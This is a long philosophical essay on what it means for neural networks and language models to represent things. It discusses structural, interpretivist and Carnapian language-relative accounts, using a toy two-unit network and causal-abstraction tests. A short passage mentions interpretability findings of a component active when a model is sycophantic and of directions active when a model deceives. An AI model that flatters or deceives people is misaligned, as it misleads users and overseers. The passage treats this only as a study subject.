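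Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether a match with the world explains a model's success. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two models, then moved the state for each city away from its correct position. The models became much worse at identifying each city's country. Moving states towards the correct position helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best performance.

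Williams has two reservations about this experiment. Both models had only been trained to predict text, so by Shea's standard the experimenters should have measured whether the answers became less probable, not whether they became less true. They also didn't compare the map with the alternative, the statistics of place names. Williams proposes an experiment that would make this comparison. "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer so that its states matched either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change helped the model more.

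On the structural view, a language model represents geography if its processing depends on relations between its states for places, and it performs better the more closely those relations match the real ones between the places. It would not represent geography if a closer match with word statistics always helped more than a closer match with the real relations. Williams concludes only that text-only models *could* represent the world in this way. The case for structural representation is stronger when the subject is text itself. The curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku arranges character counts in order, and the model appears to use the curve's shape to compare the current count with the line width.

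"Structuralism" has another meaning in the philosophy of science, where it concerns whether scientists discover structures in nature or impose them. The November 2025 study *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* sorted five papers by what they assume about this. It classed three as "structural idealism", which treats structures as human constructs for organising experience and making predictions, and none as "structural realism", which holds that the structures exist in nature. The study concludes that machine learning has "overwhelmingly" adopted this pragmatic attitude, but five papers classified by one person are too little evidence for that claim. The sample also left out researchers who speak of a network's "ground truth" features, and including them would probably have changed the result.

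### What an interpretation explains

Both answers so far look for a fact that fixes a state's content whether or not anyone interprets it, whereas interpretivists start with the interpreter. In 1973, Davidson described what he called radical interpretation, the task of working out a person's beliefs, desires and language from behaviour alone, with no prior knowledge of any of them. David Lewis replied with a version in which we may use every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" belongs to the same tradition as Davidson's proposal. We treat a system as having beliefs and desires, and the success of the resulting explanations justifies doing so. Frances Egan similarly regards the contents that cognitive scientists assign to internal states as posits of a theory rather than intrinsic properties of the states.

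For an interpretivist, the person who sees a horse in fog mistakenly believes it is a dog, because attributing that belief makes the best sense of their behaviour. They call out to the animal as they would to a dog, and are surprised when it neighs. If the content were "dog or horse in fog", their surprise would be unexplained.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that we can understand how representational explanations work without defining representation. If you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach, you might treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and some of its circuits as AND-gates. You could then use logic to model the wiring and predict what the machine will do. Richmond suggests that neuroscientists do something similar when they say that a brain area represents faces. They use a relation in the environment, between an object's visible features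 and its being a face, as a model of what happens in the brain.

On Richmond's account, calling something a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the model. Someone who sees a face in an electrical outlet has departed from the relation between features and faces. Scientists can ignore the departure if it is only noise, or study it if it reveals how the process works. They don't first have to decide whether the brain area "really" represents faces or face-like objects. Richmond calls this methodological nominalism. He thinks we can explain the science without a representation relation, though he doesn't deny that there is one.

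The two-unit network shows how one reading can be more useful than another. We can read its output as the number of ones minus twice AND, or as OR minus AND, and both are correct for every input. Suppose h2 sticks at 0. On the first reading, the only fault is the missing AND, because the count is still right. On the second, the supposed OR signal, h1 − h2, is also wrong, because it becomes 2 for the input (1, 1). The first reading is therefore better for repairing the network, though either works for predicting what the undamaged network will do.

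#### From concepts to beliefs and goals

An interpretation of a language model needs more than a list of concepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We would also need to know whether the model has the proposition as a goal, believes it or is merely supposing it. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the project of finding them propositional interpretability. His long-term aim is a "thought log", which for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

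Chalmers isn't committed to interpretivism. He thinks a theory of content will probably have to combine the information a state carries with how the system uses it. He also allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees. This lets researchers look for a model's goals without first deciding whether it is conscious.

Existing methods are a long way from a thought log. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when given a prompt about a tower in Rome, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so it is doubtful that the edit changed a single robust belief. Feng and colleagues (2024) can read out simple propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, by detecting the name and the country and checking whether the model has bound them together.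 This works only for kinds of proposition that the researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't require that choice, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. Models' written reasoning does contain whole propositions, but it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer.

Templeton and colleagues found a component that is active when a model is being sycophantic. Chalmers also points out that people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the component might reflect a trait of the model rather than something it represents. Similarly, a direction that is active whenever a model deceives someone might not represent deception.

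Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for beliefs. The states we read as beliefs should be mostly accurate on matters the model could be expected to know. They should be coherent, so that a model which treats a statement as very likely treats its negation as unlikely. The same way of reading them should work uniformly across subjects. And the model should use them in deciding what to do. Accuracy on one dataset meets these standards only in part. The older probe that passed von Klinski and colleagues' tests, and then failed when the model was playing a character, seems not to have met the uniformity standard.

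An interpretivist would say that a language model represents a statement as false if this reading explains what the model does better than the alternatives. The reading fails if another predicts more. In von Klinski and colleagues' sums, for example, the reading "obedience" predicts most of the older probes' scores better than "truth" does.

The usual objection is that interpretation is too easy and depends too much on us. Nearly any device can be described as having goals, and several descriptions may fit equally well. If we choose between them for our own convenience, it seems odd to say we have discovered what the model represents.

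Richmond can reply that although we choose the question, we don't choose whether the answer works. Activity in a rat's hippocampus correlates both with where the rat is and with where it is about to turn. The second correlation exists only because rats tend to move to one side before turning, so scientists have good reason to model the activity as representing location. Describing something as a representation also isn't always useful. We could say that the governor on a steam engine represents speed, but its mechanics are so simple that we would learn little by doing so. Chalmers argues that a complete account of a large language model's calculations might predict its actions better, but people couldn't follow it, and it would miss generalisations that we can capture by describing the model's beliefs and goals.

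This reply seems good enough for prediction. If two readings lead us to expect the same behaviour in every situation, a safety team loses little by leaving the choice open. The reply won't satisfy someone who thinks there is a further fact about which reading is true.

### Do these theories assume what they should explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues more broadly that the leading theories can explain how a physical system first comes to represent something only by assuming that it already represents things. The kind of state Wu means has to be about something, the system has to use it according to what it is about, and its being wrong has to count as a failure for the system itself.

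Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but objects to the teleosemantic claim that selection favoured certain states because they guided behaviour. A state can guide behaviour only if other parts of the organism already use it as a guide, and Wu thinks that using a state this way is the ability we wanted to explain. The objection also applies to structural theories, because a structural representation differs from a mere detector in how later processes use it.

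An obvious response is that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Wu replies that some stopping points are worse than others. Early geneticists could use genes to explain inheritance without knowing what genes were made of. But nobody could appeal to genetic replication to explain how the first replicator arose.

The charge does little to weaken these theories as answers to the disjunction problem, since Wu grants that teleosemantics aims to explain what a state represents, given that it represents something. Teleosemantics may also be able to answer the charge as an account of how states come to represent at all. When training of the two-unit network begins, h2 has random weights and signals nothing in particular, and the output unit just adds up what it receives. Training then adjusts the weights into and out of h2 together, so the output unit never needs to use h2 as a sign of anything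 before h2 has become one.

Wu would say that this describes a physical process without explaining why its result counts as a representation. But teleosemanticists define a representation as a state that has acquired such a role through such a process. We can reject that definition without finding it circular. Wu could also say that h2 is too simple to be a representation, since the network can't register its own errors. That may be right, but then the disagreement is about how demanding the definition should be.

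Wu doubts that language models have representations of this kind, and cites evaluations in which the models did worse when the usual associations between words no longer pointed to the right answer. Those evaluations date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. Williams's experiment with capitals would be a better test in any case, because it compares the two explanations inside the model instead of inferring one from the model's mistakes.

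According to Wu, the charge also applies to interpretivists, because they still have to say what makes a system eligible for interpretation. Richmond's approach suggests that the success of the explanations is all that makes a system eligible. The question is then whether talk of representations is worth adopting for a given purpose, which is close to how Carnap thought we should treat such questions.

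## Carnap on internal and external questions

Rudolf Carnap developed this approach while defending himself against philosophers who shared most of his views. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of empiricists, who thought all knowledge of the world comes from experience. Empiricism makes it awkward to talk about abstract entities, such as numbers, properties and propositions (what declarative sentences express), because nobody has observed them.

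Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, describes how empiricists who distrust numbers usually deal with them. Some treat mathematics as the manipulation of meaningless symbols. This is harder to do in physics, because physicists use numbers to report measurements and make predictions. A physicist who distrusts numbers will probably keep using them but feel uneasy about it.

Carnap's own difficulty arose in semantics, the theory of meaning and truth, where he said that the word "five" designates a number and the sentence "Chicago is large" designates a proposition. Gilbert Ryle objected that this treats every meaningful word like the name "Fido", as if it had to name some object. Ernest Nagel asked for evidence that propositions exist. Carnap answered that accepting numbers or propositions means accepting a way of speaking, which doesn't require evidence of that kind.

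### Building a framework

Someone who wants to talk about a new kind of entity needs new expressions and rules for using them. Carnap calls such a system a linguistic framework. For the natural numbers, it has four parts:

| Added to the language | Examples |
|---|---|
| Numerals | "five", as in "there are five books on the table" |
| A general term | "number", as in "five is a number" |
| Words for properties, relations and functions | "prime", "greater than", "plus" |
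| Variables and quantifiers, with the usual rules of deduction | "for every n", "there is an n such that" |

The general term and the variables are the essential parts of a linguistic framework. People can say "I have ten fingers" without treating ten as an object. Once they can also say "there is an n such that", and put "ten" in place of n, numbers are among the things they talk about.

His simplest example is the "thing language", in which we talk about observable objects and events in space and time. Its rules determine which observations count for or against a statement. We learn this language as children and usually follow its rules from habit, but Carnap thinks philosophers could write them down. Under these rules, recognising something as real means placing it among other real things, at a particular position and time. Asking whether King Arthur actually lived means asking whether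 he has such a place.

The rules also answer some questions about what the new entities are like. Bertrand Russell had taken propositions to be mental events. Carnap replies that they aren't mental, because his framework lets us state that propositions exist without mentioning anyone's mind. Any further description is optional, though it may help a learner, just as picturing the atoms of a gas as small balls helps a physics student.

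### Two ways to ask whether there are numbers

An internal question is one that we ask within a framework and answer by its rules. To find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, we look. To find out whether there is a prime number greater than 100, we calculate. If 101 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no greater than 10, but 2, 3, 5 and 7 all fail to divide it. So 101 is prime, and therefore

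∃n (n is prime and n > 100),

where "∃n" means "there is an n such that". This is an analytic truth, meaning that it follows from the rules of the language whatever the world is like. A synthetic truth, such as that there is paper on the desk, also depends on the world.

"Are there numbers?" is even easier to answer as an internal question. Five is a number, so

∃n (n is a number).

Philosophers have argued at length on both sides of this question, so they presumably mean something else by it. Carnap imagines asking them whether they want to know if the framework of numbers would turn out to be empty. They would probably say no, because their question comes before anyone accepts the framework. They want to know whether numbers are real in a sense that would entitle us to talk about them, which Carnap calls an external question.

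Carnap objects that nobody has given the external question a clear meaning. In the thing language, to be real is to have a place in the system, so we can't sensibly ask whether the system as a whole is real. Philosophers who use "real" in some other sense need to explain that sense. Suppose one philosopher says he can use number words as names because numbers exist, and another says there are no numbers to name. Carnap can't think of any possible evidence that both would regard as relevant. Until they agree on some, he treats their question as a pseudo-question, one that looks factual but has no factual content.

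We still have to decide whether to use the language of numbers, which is a practical question. We can judge a language by how simple, efficient and fruitful it is for our purposes, and these are matters of degree. For example, every measurement gives a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers), so physicists could use only rational numbers to describe positions in space without contradicting any observation. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, which isn't rational, so they would have to give up ordinary geometry. They use real numbers mainly because the mathematics is simpler.

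Experience can also influence the choice of framework. We use three spatial coordinates because ordinary observation strongly suggests doing so. If investigators could confirm beyond reasonable doubt that a ball had got out of a sealed box at a séance, Carnap thinks it might be advisable to use four.

"Are there really space-time points?" can mean several things. As an internal question, it has a trivial answer. It may also be a misleading way of asking whether we should adopt a certain language, or whether that language would be useful given our experience. Its usefulness is a factual matter, but we can't answer with a plain yes or no.

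Carnap warns against taking the success of the thing language as evidence that the world of things is real. Its success shows only that we would do well to keep using it. A realist will object that the language succeeds *because* there are things. If this means that we see the table because there is a table in front of us, Carnap could agree, since that is an ordinary explanation within the thing language. He would deny that this explanation gives the language any further justification from outside.

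### The principle of tolerance

Carnap had taken a similar view of logic in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). As *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton, 2021) explains, logicians had discovered contradictions in set theory, and rival schools were arguing about how to rebuild mathematics. Russell thought that logic describes the world as zoology does, but more abstractly. If so, at most one of two conflicting logics can be right. Carnap came to think that logical truths rest entirely on rules of language, which would make rival logics different languages. A set of rules may be more or less useful, but it is hard to see how it could be true or false.

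Carnap summed up his principle of tolerance in the phrase "In logic, there are no morals". Under this principle, people may build whatever logic they like, provided they state its rules clearly instead of arguing about what numbers really are. In 1934 he required the rules to be syntactic, meaning that they concern only the form of expressions, but he later allowed rules of meaning as well.

Tolerance applies to languages, not to what people assert in them. Someone who has adopted ordinary arithmetic cannot ask us to tolerate the claim that 101 is divisible by 7. In 1950, Carnap recommended caution about assertions but wanted philosophers to be "tolerant in permitting linguistic forms". He thought banning forms of language in advance had slowed science down, and that scientists would drop the useless ones anyway. He extended the same tolerance to his critics. He accepted that they might be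 right that semantics can do without abstract entities, but said that to show this they would have to build a semantics without them that achieved essentially the same results more simply.

### Quine's objections

Carnap's best-known critic was W. V. Quine. In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, Quine (1951) begins from a point on which they agreed. A person can call fish aquatic without believing in an abstract object called fishhood, but anyone who claims that there are prime numbers above a hundred has to count numbers among the possible values of their variables. For Quine, a theory is committed to the entities that its variables must take as values.

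His first objection concerns the way Carnap divides up questions of existence. If we reserve the letter n for numbers, "Are there numbers?" asks whether n has any values at all. Quine calls this a category question. "Are there primes above a hundred?" asks whether some of those values have a further property, which makes it a subclass question. But we could also use a single variable, x, for everything:

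∃x (x is a number)

∃x (x is a black swan).

Now both are subclass questions, and numbers no longer have a special status. Mathematicians switch between these notations for convenience. In a book on probability, an author may reserve p, q and r for the real numbers between 0 and 1 to avoid repeating the restriction. Nobody thinks this gives the existence of those numbers a different status.

Quine concedes that Carnap doesn't need this division. It would be enough if "there are numbers" were analytic and "there are black swans" synthetic. Then only the second would make a claim about the world, and a dispute about the first could only be about which language to use.

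The more serious objection is therefore that there is no clear distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. Quine had argued for this in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, published the same year. One of his examples was "Everything green is extended", meaning that anything green takes up space. He couldn't say whether this was analytic, and he thought this was because the meaning of "analytic" was unclear, rather than the meaning of "green" or "extended".

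Quine thinks experience tests science as a whole, not one statement at a time. Reports of observations are at one end of a scale, the basic principles of quantum theory are further along, and mathematics and claims about what exists are perhaps further still, but they differ only in degree. He accepts that we choose a framework because it is convenient, but "only if the same be conceded for every scientific hypothesis". We would then have the same kind of reason for believing in numbers as for believing in electrons.

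Carnap's own example of the séance seems to help Quine. If physicists adopted a fourth spatial coordinate after watching a ball leave a sealed box, we would naturally say they had changed their minds about space. Carnap would say they had adopted a new language in response to new facts, but it isn't obvious what difference this redescription makes to the physicists.

### Replies to Quine

Carnap quickly drafted a reply, though it didn't appear in print until 1990. Broughton quotes his answer to the example about green. In daily life nobody applies "green" to a single point, which has no size, so English usage has never settled whether a point could be green. Nor has it settled whether an animal just like a mouse, but as large as a cat, would count as a mouse. Carnap concluded that the trouble is that English is vague. We can call a sentence analytic only in a language with explicit rules.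 If we adopt a rule that only extended things are green, "Everything green is extended" is analytic in our language.

This is a good answer to the complaint that "analytic" is unclear, but it doesn't answer Quine's point about testing science as a whole. Quine could let us list some sentences and label them "rules". If a failed prediction then leads one scientist to give up a sentence on the list and another to give up one that isn't, Carnap can say that the first has changed language and the second has changed belief. Quine will ask why this difference matters if both had the same reasons.

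*Carnap's Metaontology* (Eklund 2013) gives a more effective reply. Carnap distinguishes internal questions, practical questions about which language to use, and pseudo-questions. If Quine is right, the first two can't be sharply separated, because choosing a language is much like choosing a theory. But this doesn't make the pseudo-questions meaningful. Someone who follows Quine and accepts numbers for the sake of science can still be baffled by the question of whether numbers also *really* exist.

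Eklund also points out that we can sometimes easily tell a change of language from a change of belief. If he decides to use "red" for the colour everyone else calls green, he can say "grass is red" without disagreeing with anyone about grass. That is surely right, but it doesn't show that every case is clear, since the physicists at the séance may be changing their language and their beliefs at once.

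Philosophers still disagree about whether Quine's objections apply to Carnap's view at all. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms do not undermine Carnap's central points, though he thinks Quine is largely responsible for the common belief that the distinction was refuted long ago. Other commentators say that Quine misread Carnap when he treated the distinction as one between category and subclass questions. Morris (2023), in *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories*, defends Quine's reading, at least for external questions about existence.

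The charge that Quine misread Carnap seems too strong, though there is some evidence for it. Carnap says that external questions concern a whole system of entities, which fits Quine's reading. But he also allows the same words, "Are there numbers?", to express either an internal or an external question, so the form of the sentence can't distinguish the two. Quine recognized this, since he says that a category question becomes internal when we treat it as a question within a language we have already adopted.

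In practice, Carnap and Quine did not disagree much. Carnap was pleased to find Quine recommending "tolerance and an experimental spirit" in choosing what to accept. Eklund goes further and doubts that they had a clear dispute about whether it makes sense to ask what exists, though they certainly disagreed about analytic truth.

### What is a framework?

Philosophers disagree about what a framework is, which makes the distinction harder to judge. Eklund compares two readings. On the first, a framework is a language or part of one, and the same string of words can be true in one language and false in another because it means different things in each. On the second, a framework is more like a worldview, and a single claim can be true relative to one framework and false relative to another, as moral relativists believe about right and wrong. Eklund thinks the first reading fits Carnap's text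 far better, because Carnap never says that truths about numbers or things are true only relative to a framework.

Broughton quotes an earlier paper in which Eklund asks whether the tomato is a fruit. We might be asking whether "the tomato is a fruit" is true in English, or whether we would do better to speak a slightly different English. But we would be confused if we set both questions aside and asked whether the tomato is *really* a fruit, independently of any language. Broughton concludes that Eklund takes frameworks to be natural languages or slight variations on them.

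If that is all Carnap meant, his distinction is sound but rather trivial. Eklund sees the problem, which is that metaphysicians will deny that they are trying to ask a question in no language. They can also reply that some languages describe the world better than others. Eklund borrows an example from Cian Dorr, in which speakers of an impoverished English can't refer to anything beyond a certain distance from the Earth. This restriction might be convenient for some purposes, but their language leaves out most of the universe. If a language without numbers is impoverished in the same way, the believer in numbers has won the dispute over whether numbers exist.

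Carnap can answer that analytic truths don't depend on how the world is, so if the framework of numbers adds only analytic truths, a language without it leaves out no facts. But this answer relies on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected. Eklund finds problems with every reading of Carnap he considers, including one on which Carnap simply believes in numbers and regards their existence as analytic.

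Broughton argues that Carnap's frameworks can't be natural languages, for three reasons. First, Carnap repeatedly describes constructing frameworks and introducing variables, but nobody constructed English, and everyday English has no variables. Second, we can ask in English which language to adopt. If every question in English were internal, this practical question would be too, but Carnap calls it external. Third, Carnap says that some sentences are analytic in a framework, but he denies that any sentence of a natural language is analytic.

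Broughton identifies frameworks with what Carnap called semantical systems. These are formal languages with rules for forming sentences and rules for when each sentence is true. They also have a function c(e, h), which measures from 0 to 1 how strongly evidence e supports hypothesis h. Carnap wanted philosophers to build such systems for scientists to use, replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones.

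The third reason is the strongest. The second is weaker, because a framework could be *part* of English, and we could then discuss it in the rest of English. Broughton considers this defence and replies that Eklund never explains which part of English belongs to the framework. But Carnap describes someone who adds new ways of speaking to "his language", which suggests that a framework can be an addition to a larger language.

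Carnap's examples also pose a problem for Broughton. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is plain English, and nobody learns a formal system in childhood. Broughton responds by counting a question as internal if we can straightforwardly translate it into some framework. That depends on whether the speaker can say what would make the answer yes or no and what evidence would count. Most people can do that for a question about paper on a desk. According to Carnap, the philosophers who ask whether numbers really exist have not done so.

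These disputes may be one reason commentators classify Carnap so differently. Arroyo and da Silva (2022), in *Taking Models Seriously and Being a Linguistic Realist*, list writers who call him an anti-realist, a Platonic realist or neutral, and propose "linguistic realist" themselves.

### Rival translations

Nine years after his paper on Carnap, Quine raised a problem about finding out what other people's words mean. He imagined a linguist studying a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing to other rabbits and asking "Gavagai?". The speakers always agree.

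However, wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, and pointing at the rabbit means pointing at its parts too. The tests therefore fit "attached rabbit part" equally well. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot, which are different parts, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. But that requires translating the speakers' word for "same". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as", and the answers will still fit.

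Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers do and would do, yet disagree with each other. He thought that in such cases there is no further fact about which manual is right, a thesis called the indeterminacy of translation. The rabbit example mainly concerns what single words refer to, but he believed the indeterminacy also affects the meanings of whole sentences.

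Quine's view of translation is a problem for anyone who says that two people are using different frameworks. Suppose a colleague says "There are no numbers". She might be denying what we believe, or she might be using "number" differently. If each reading is supported by a translation that fits everything she says and does, Quine would deny that there is a fact about which reading is correct.

Quine needed something like this contrast himself, since, as Eklund points out, Quine held that someone who seems to deny an obvious logical truth can't mean what we mean by the logical words. Eklund suggests that we could express Carnap's claim about different languages in terms of which translations are acceptable, without appealing to meanings.

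Stating rules excludes some rival translations but not all of them. If our colleague tells us how she uses "number", we still have to understand her explanation. Broughton notices a similar difficulty in Carnap's framework for arithmetic. One of its rules is that the values of the variables are natural numbers, which seems to assume that we already know what natural numbers are. Carnap later said that we should treat such remarks as a teaching aid and not take them literally.

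### Stating the rules first

Carnap asked the two philosophers arguing about numbers to explain their question in a way both could accept, and to say what would count as evidence for an answer. This request doesn't depend on his sharp separation between choosing a language and forming a belief, which is hard to maintain after Quine. A follower of Quine can make the same request, because we can't tell which entities a theory is committed to until someone states it clearly enough to show what its variables range over.

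This demand, taken too strictly, would rule out many good questions. People looked for things on their desks long before any philosopher proposed writing down the rules of the thing language. A more reasonable demand is that people state their rules only when they can't agree on what would settle a question. If two people disagree about whether there are mice as large as cats, they should first decide whether they would call an animal of that size a mouse, and then look for one.

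## Fifth view: what counts as a representation depends on a chosen language

The language-relative account applies Carnap's demand for stated rules to disputes such as whether the two-unit network represents OR. On this account, a structure in a network represents a concept only relative to a stated framework. "This layer represents OR" is therefore incomplete until we know the framework, just as "the shop is on the left" is incomplete until we know which way the speaker is facing.

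### What a framework fixes

For a network, a framework needs four parts.

| Part | What it fixes | Example for the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The variables, their possible values, and rules relating them to the inputs and the output | OR and AND, each 0 or 1, with y = OR − AND |
| Readout maps | Which functions may translate the network's state into values of the variables | Any invertible linear function |
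| Inputs | The cases that the claim covers | All four pairs |
| Test | Which interventions to try, and how many must succeed | Swap a variable between every pair of inputs; all 16 outputs must match |

The chosen language resembles the formal languages that Broughton identifies with Carnap's frameworks. The readout maps connect the words to the network, and the inputs and the test determine what counts as evidence.

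Suppose an admissible map τ translates the hidden state h into values for the variables. To set a variable V to the value v, we translate the state, change that one value and translate back:

h′ = τ⁻¹(τ(h) with V replaced by v).

We then run the rest of the network from h′. In this framework, a structure represents V if some admissible map reads the right value of V from it on the stated inputs, and if the network's output matches the rules often enough to pass the test when we intervene through that map.

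Changing one part of the framework can change whether the hidden layer counts as representing OR. Here are six ways to ask whether it does. A swap sets OR to the value it has on another input, as in the earlier tests of causal abstraction.

| Rule for the output | Permitted readout | How we read y | Swaps of OR that match the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR − AND | One unit per variable, copied directly | Exactly | None possible, since no unit has the values of OR |
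| OR − AND | OR is 1 if h1 is above ½; AND is h2 | Exactly | 10 of 16 |
| OR − AND | Rotations | Exactly | 10 of 16 |
| OR − AND | Invertible linear functions | Exactly | 16 of 16 |
| 1 if OR and NAND are both 1, otherwise 0 | Invertible linear functions plus a constant | Exactly | 15 of 16 |
| The same | The same | Above ½ counts as 1 | 16 of 16 |

The readout in the second row gives the correct value of OR on every input. But swapping h1 matches on 10 pairs, the same number as leaving the network alone. So the direction (1, −1) and the threshold on h1, which looked like equally good vehicles for OR, give different results when we intervene.

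The last two rows use OR and NAND, a vocabulary that an electronics engineer might prefer. NAND is 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, and a circuit can compute XOR by checking that OR and NAND are both 1. The network outputs OR + NAND − 1, which matches the circuit's output unless OR and NAND are both 0. No input produces that combination, but one of the swaps does, and the network then outputs −1 where the circuit outputs 0. This difference matters if we need the exact number, but not if we only need to know whether it is above or below ½.

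Everyone who does the arithmetic will get the same result for each row. Some answers are also the same in every framework. For example, no map of any kind can always read x1 from the hidden layer, because the layer carries only half a bit of information about x1.

### Who has proposed it

The closest published view comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. (Harding also devised the three criteria described under the second view.) They ask what it takes for a physical system to implement an algorithm. In their answer, we first redescribe the system's states with an invertible function, which they call a translation. We then sort the new variables into groups, so that each variable of the algorithm has its own group, and ignore any that are left over. The system implements the algorithm if interventions have the same effects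 in both:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the system, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the system, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ covers both the redescription and the grouping. Changing the system, running it and translating the result must give the same thing as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

Their definition is explicitly relative to a class of permitted translations, such as linear ones. They also suggest that a part of the system inherits its content from the variable it corresponds to, so permitting more translations may lead to more claims about representation. They conclude that such claims are closely connected to our aims in explaining the system.

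Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a specified family of predictors, and Lee and colleagues want any claim of linear representation to state the data and the permitted error. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps of bounded size in its definition of a representation. Baker and colleagues say that what counts as a representation may vary with the system, the investigator and the investigator's goals.

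The forum post *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment* approaches the same idea by modeling a network as F(x) = R(O(x)), where the "ontology" O sorts the input into categories and the "reasoner" R acts on them. It points out that several such pairs might fit a single network, with ontologies that don't correspond to one another. The post presents this as a difficulty for alignment researchers who hope to extract *the* ontology of a network, but having several ontologies would be unsurprising if what counts as a representation depends on a chosen language.

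The remaining step is to treat the choice of vocabulary and maps as an external question in Carnap's sense. Nobody seems to have published a full version of this account for neural networks, so it is best read as a proposal built from these works, not an established position.

### Two vocabularies for one network

Two of the vocabularies we have used for the two-unit network make the same predictions about its ordinary behaviour:

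- Vocabulary A has OR = h1 − h2 and AND = h2, with y = OR − AND.
- Vocabulary B has count = h1 and AND = h2, with y = count − 2AND.

Both read AND from the same unit. Suppose someone gives the network the input (1, 1), which puts the hidden layer in the state (2, 1), and then sets AND to 0.

A user of vocabulary A holds OR at 1. Since h1 is the sum of OR and AND, it has to fall from 2 to 1. The state becomes (1, 0) and the network outputs 1, matching the rule's prediction of 1 − 0 = 1. A user of vocabulary B holds the count at 2, so h1 doesn't change. The state becomes (2, 0) and the network outputs 2, again as the rule predicts.

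So the effect of setting AND to 0 depends on what else is in the vocabulary, even though AND has the same values and the same unit in both vocabularies. This is also why deleting the AND entry had a different effect with each sparse dictionary.

B matches the network's units one for one, so its interventions are the ones an engineer would make by overwriting a single number. But B's altered state, (2, 0), never occurs in an ordinary run, while A's, (1, 0), occurs whenever exactly one input is 1. More generally, only one of the four combinations of values that A permits, "OR is 0 and AND is 1", puts the network in a state it never visits, compared with three of the six that B permits.

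A third vocabulary shows that even *use* can depend on the framework. Let XOR = h1 − 2h2 and AND = h2, with y = XOR. If we set AND to 0 on the input (1, 1) while holding XOR at 0, the state becomes (0, 0) and the output stays at 0, as the rule y = XOR predicts. In this vocabulary the hidden layer carries AND but doesn't use it. If "represents" is meant to imply use, the definition should therefore also require that the variable affect the output under the rules.

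Even so, not every vocabulary describes the network correctly. Suppose we keep B's variables and readouts but add a rule that AND is computed from the count, so that AND is 1 only when the count is 2. This description fits the network perfectly until we intervene, and then it fails. If we set the count to 1 on the input (1, 1), AND should fall to 0 under the new rule and the output should be 1. But the network computes h2 directly from the inputs, so h2 stays at 1 and the output is −1.

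### What translation can settle

Imagine that a user of A and a user of B write separate reports. One says that switching off AND makes the network output 1, and the other says that it makes the network output 2. They appear to contradict each other, but we can translate between their vocabularies:

OR = count − AND, and count = OR + AND.

The two people carried out different operations and called both "set AND to 0". In B, the operation that A's user carried out is "set AND to 0 and lower the count by one". B's rule predicts an output of 1 for that operation, which is what A's user reported.

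Translating from B to A is harder. B's altered state, with a count of 2 and AND at 0, would require OR to be 2, but in A, OR can only be 0 or 1. The user of A can either allow OR to take other values, in which case the rule correctly predicts an output of 2, or leave that state undescribed.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if a translation is invertible, we can combine it with a causal abstraction we have already established, and the abstraction will also hold of the redescribed network. This lets two teams check each other's findings without repeating every experiment.

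However, an operation that is simple in one vocabulary may be complicated in another. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of objects, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit has a variable for "the first pair matches", another for "the second pair matches", and an output that compares them. Another circuit also has a variable for the first pair, but its other variable holds the final answer, which it copies to the output. We can translate every state of this circuit into a state of the first one, because the second pair matches exactly when this circuit's two variables agree.

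To make the first circuit treat the first pair as matching, we set one variable to 1. In the rival, we have to set one variable and also rewire the other so that it depends only on the second pair. If we still want to say that the rival represents the sameness of the first pair the way the first circuit does, we can't identify the vehicle with a set of states. Geiger and colleagues suggest thinking of it in terms of the operation that makes the circuit represent that content.

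Some translations work in only one direction. Anyone who knows the count and AND can work out XOR, but XOR isn't enough to work out the count, because it is 0 both when the count is 0 and when it is 2. A researcher whose only variable is XOR therefore can't state or check the claim that the hidden layer distinguishes those two cases. A colleague who uses the count and AND can do both, and can also check everything the researcher says. That is a good reason to prefer the richer vocabulary for some purposes, but we can't determine from translation alone whether we need the extra detail.

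### Does it *really* represent OR?

Once we have a framework, "Does this layer represent OR?" is an internal question, and we answer it by running the test. Someone may accept the result and still ask whether the layer *really* represents OR. On the language-relative account, this is best understood as an external question about which framework to use. Carnap similarly recommended asking "What consequences will ensue if we construct a language like this or like that?" in a passage on logic quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. Richmond treats talk of representation in brains in much the same way.

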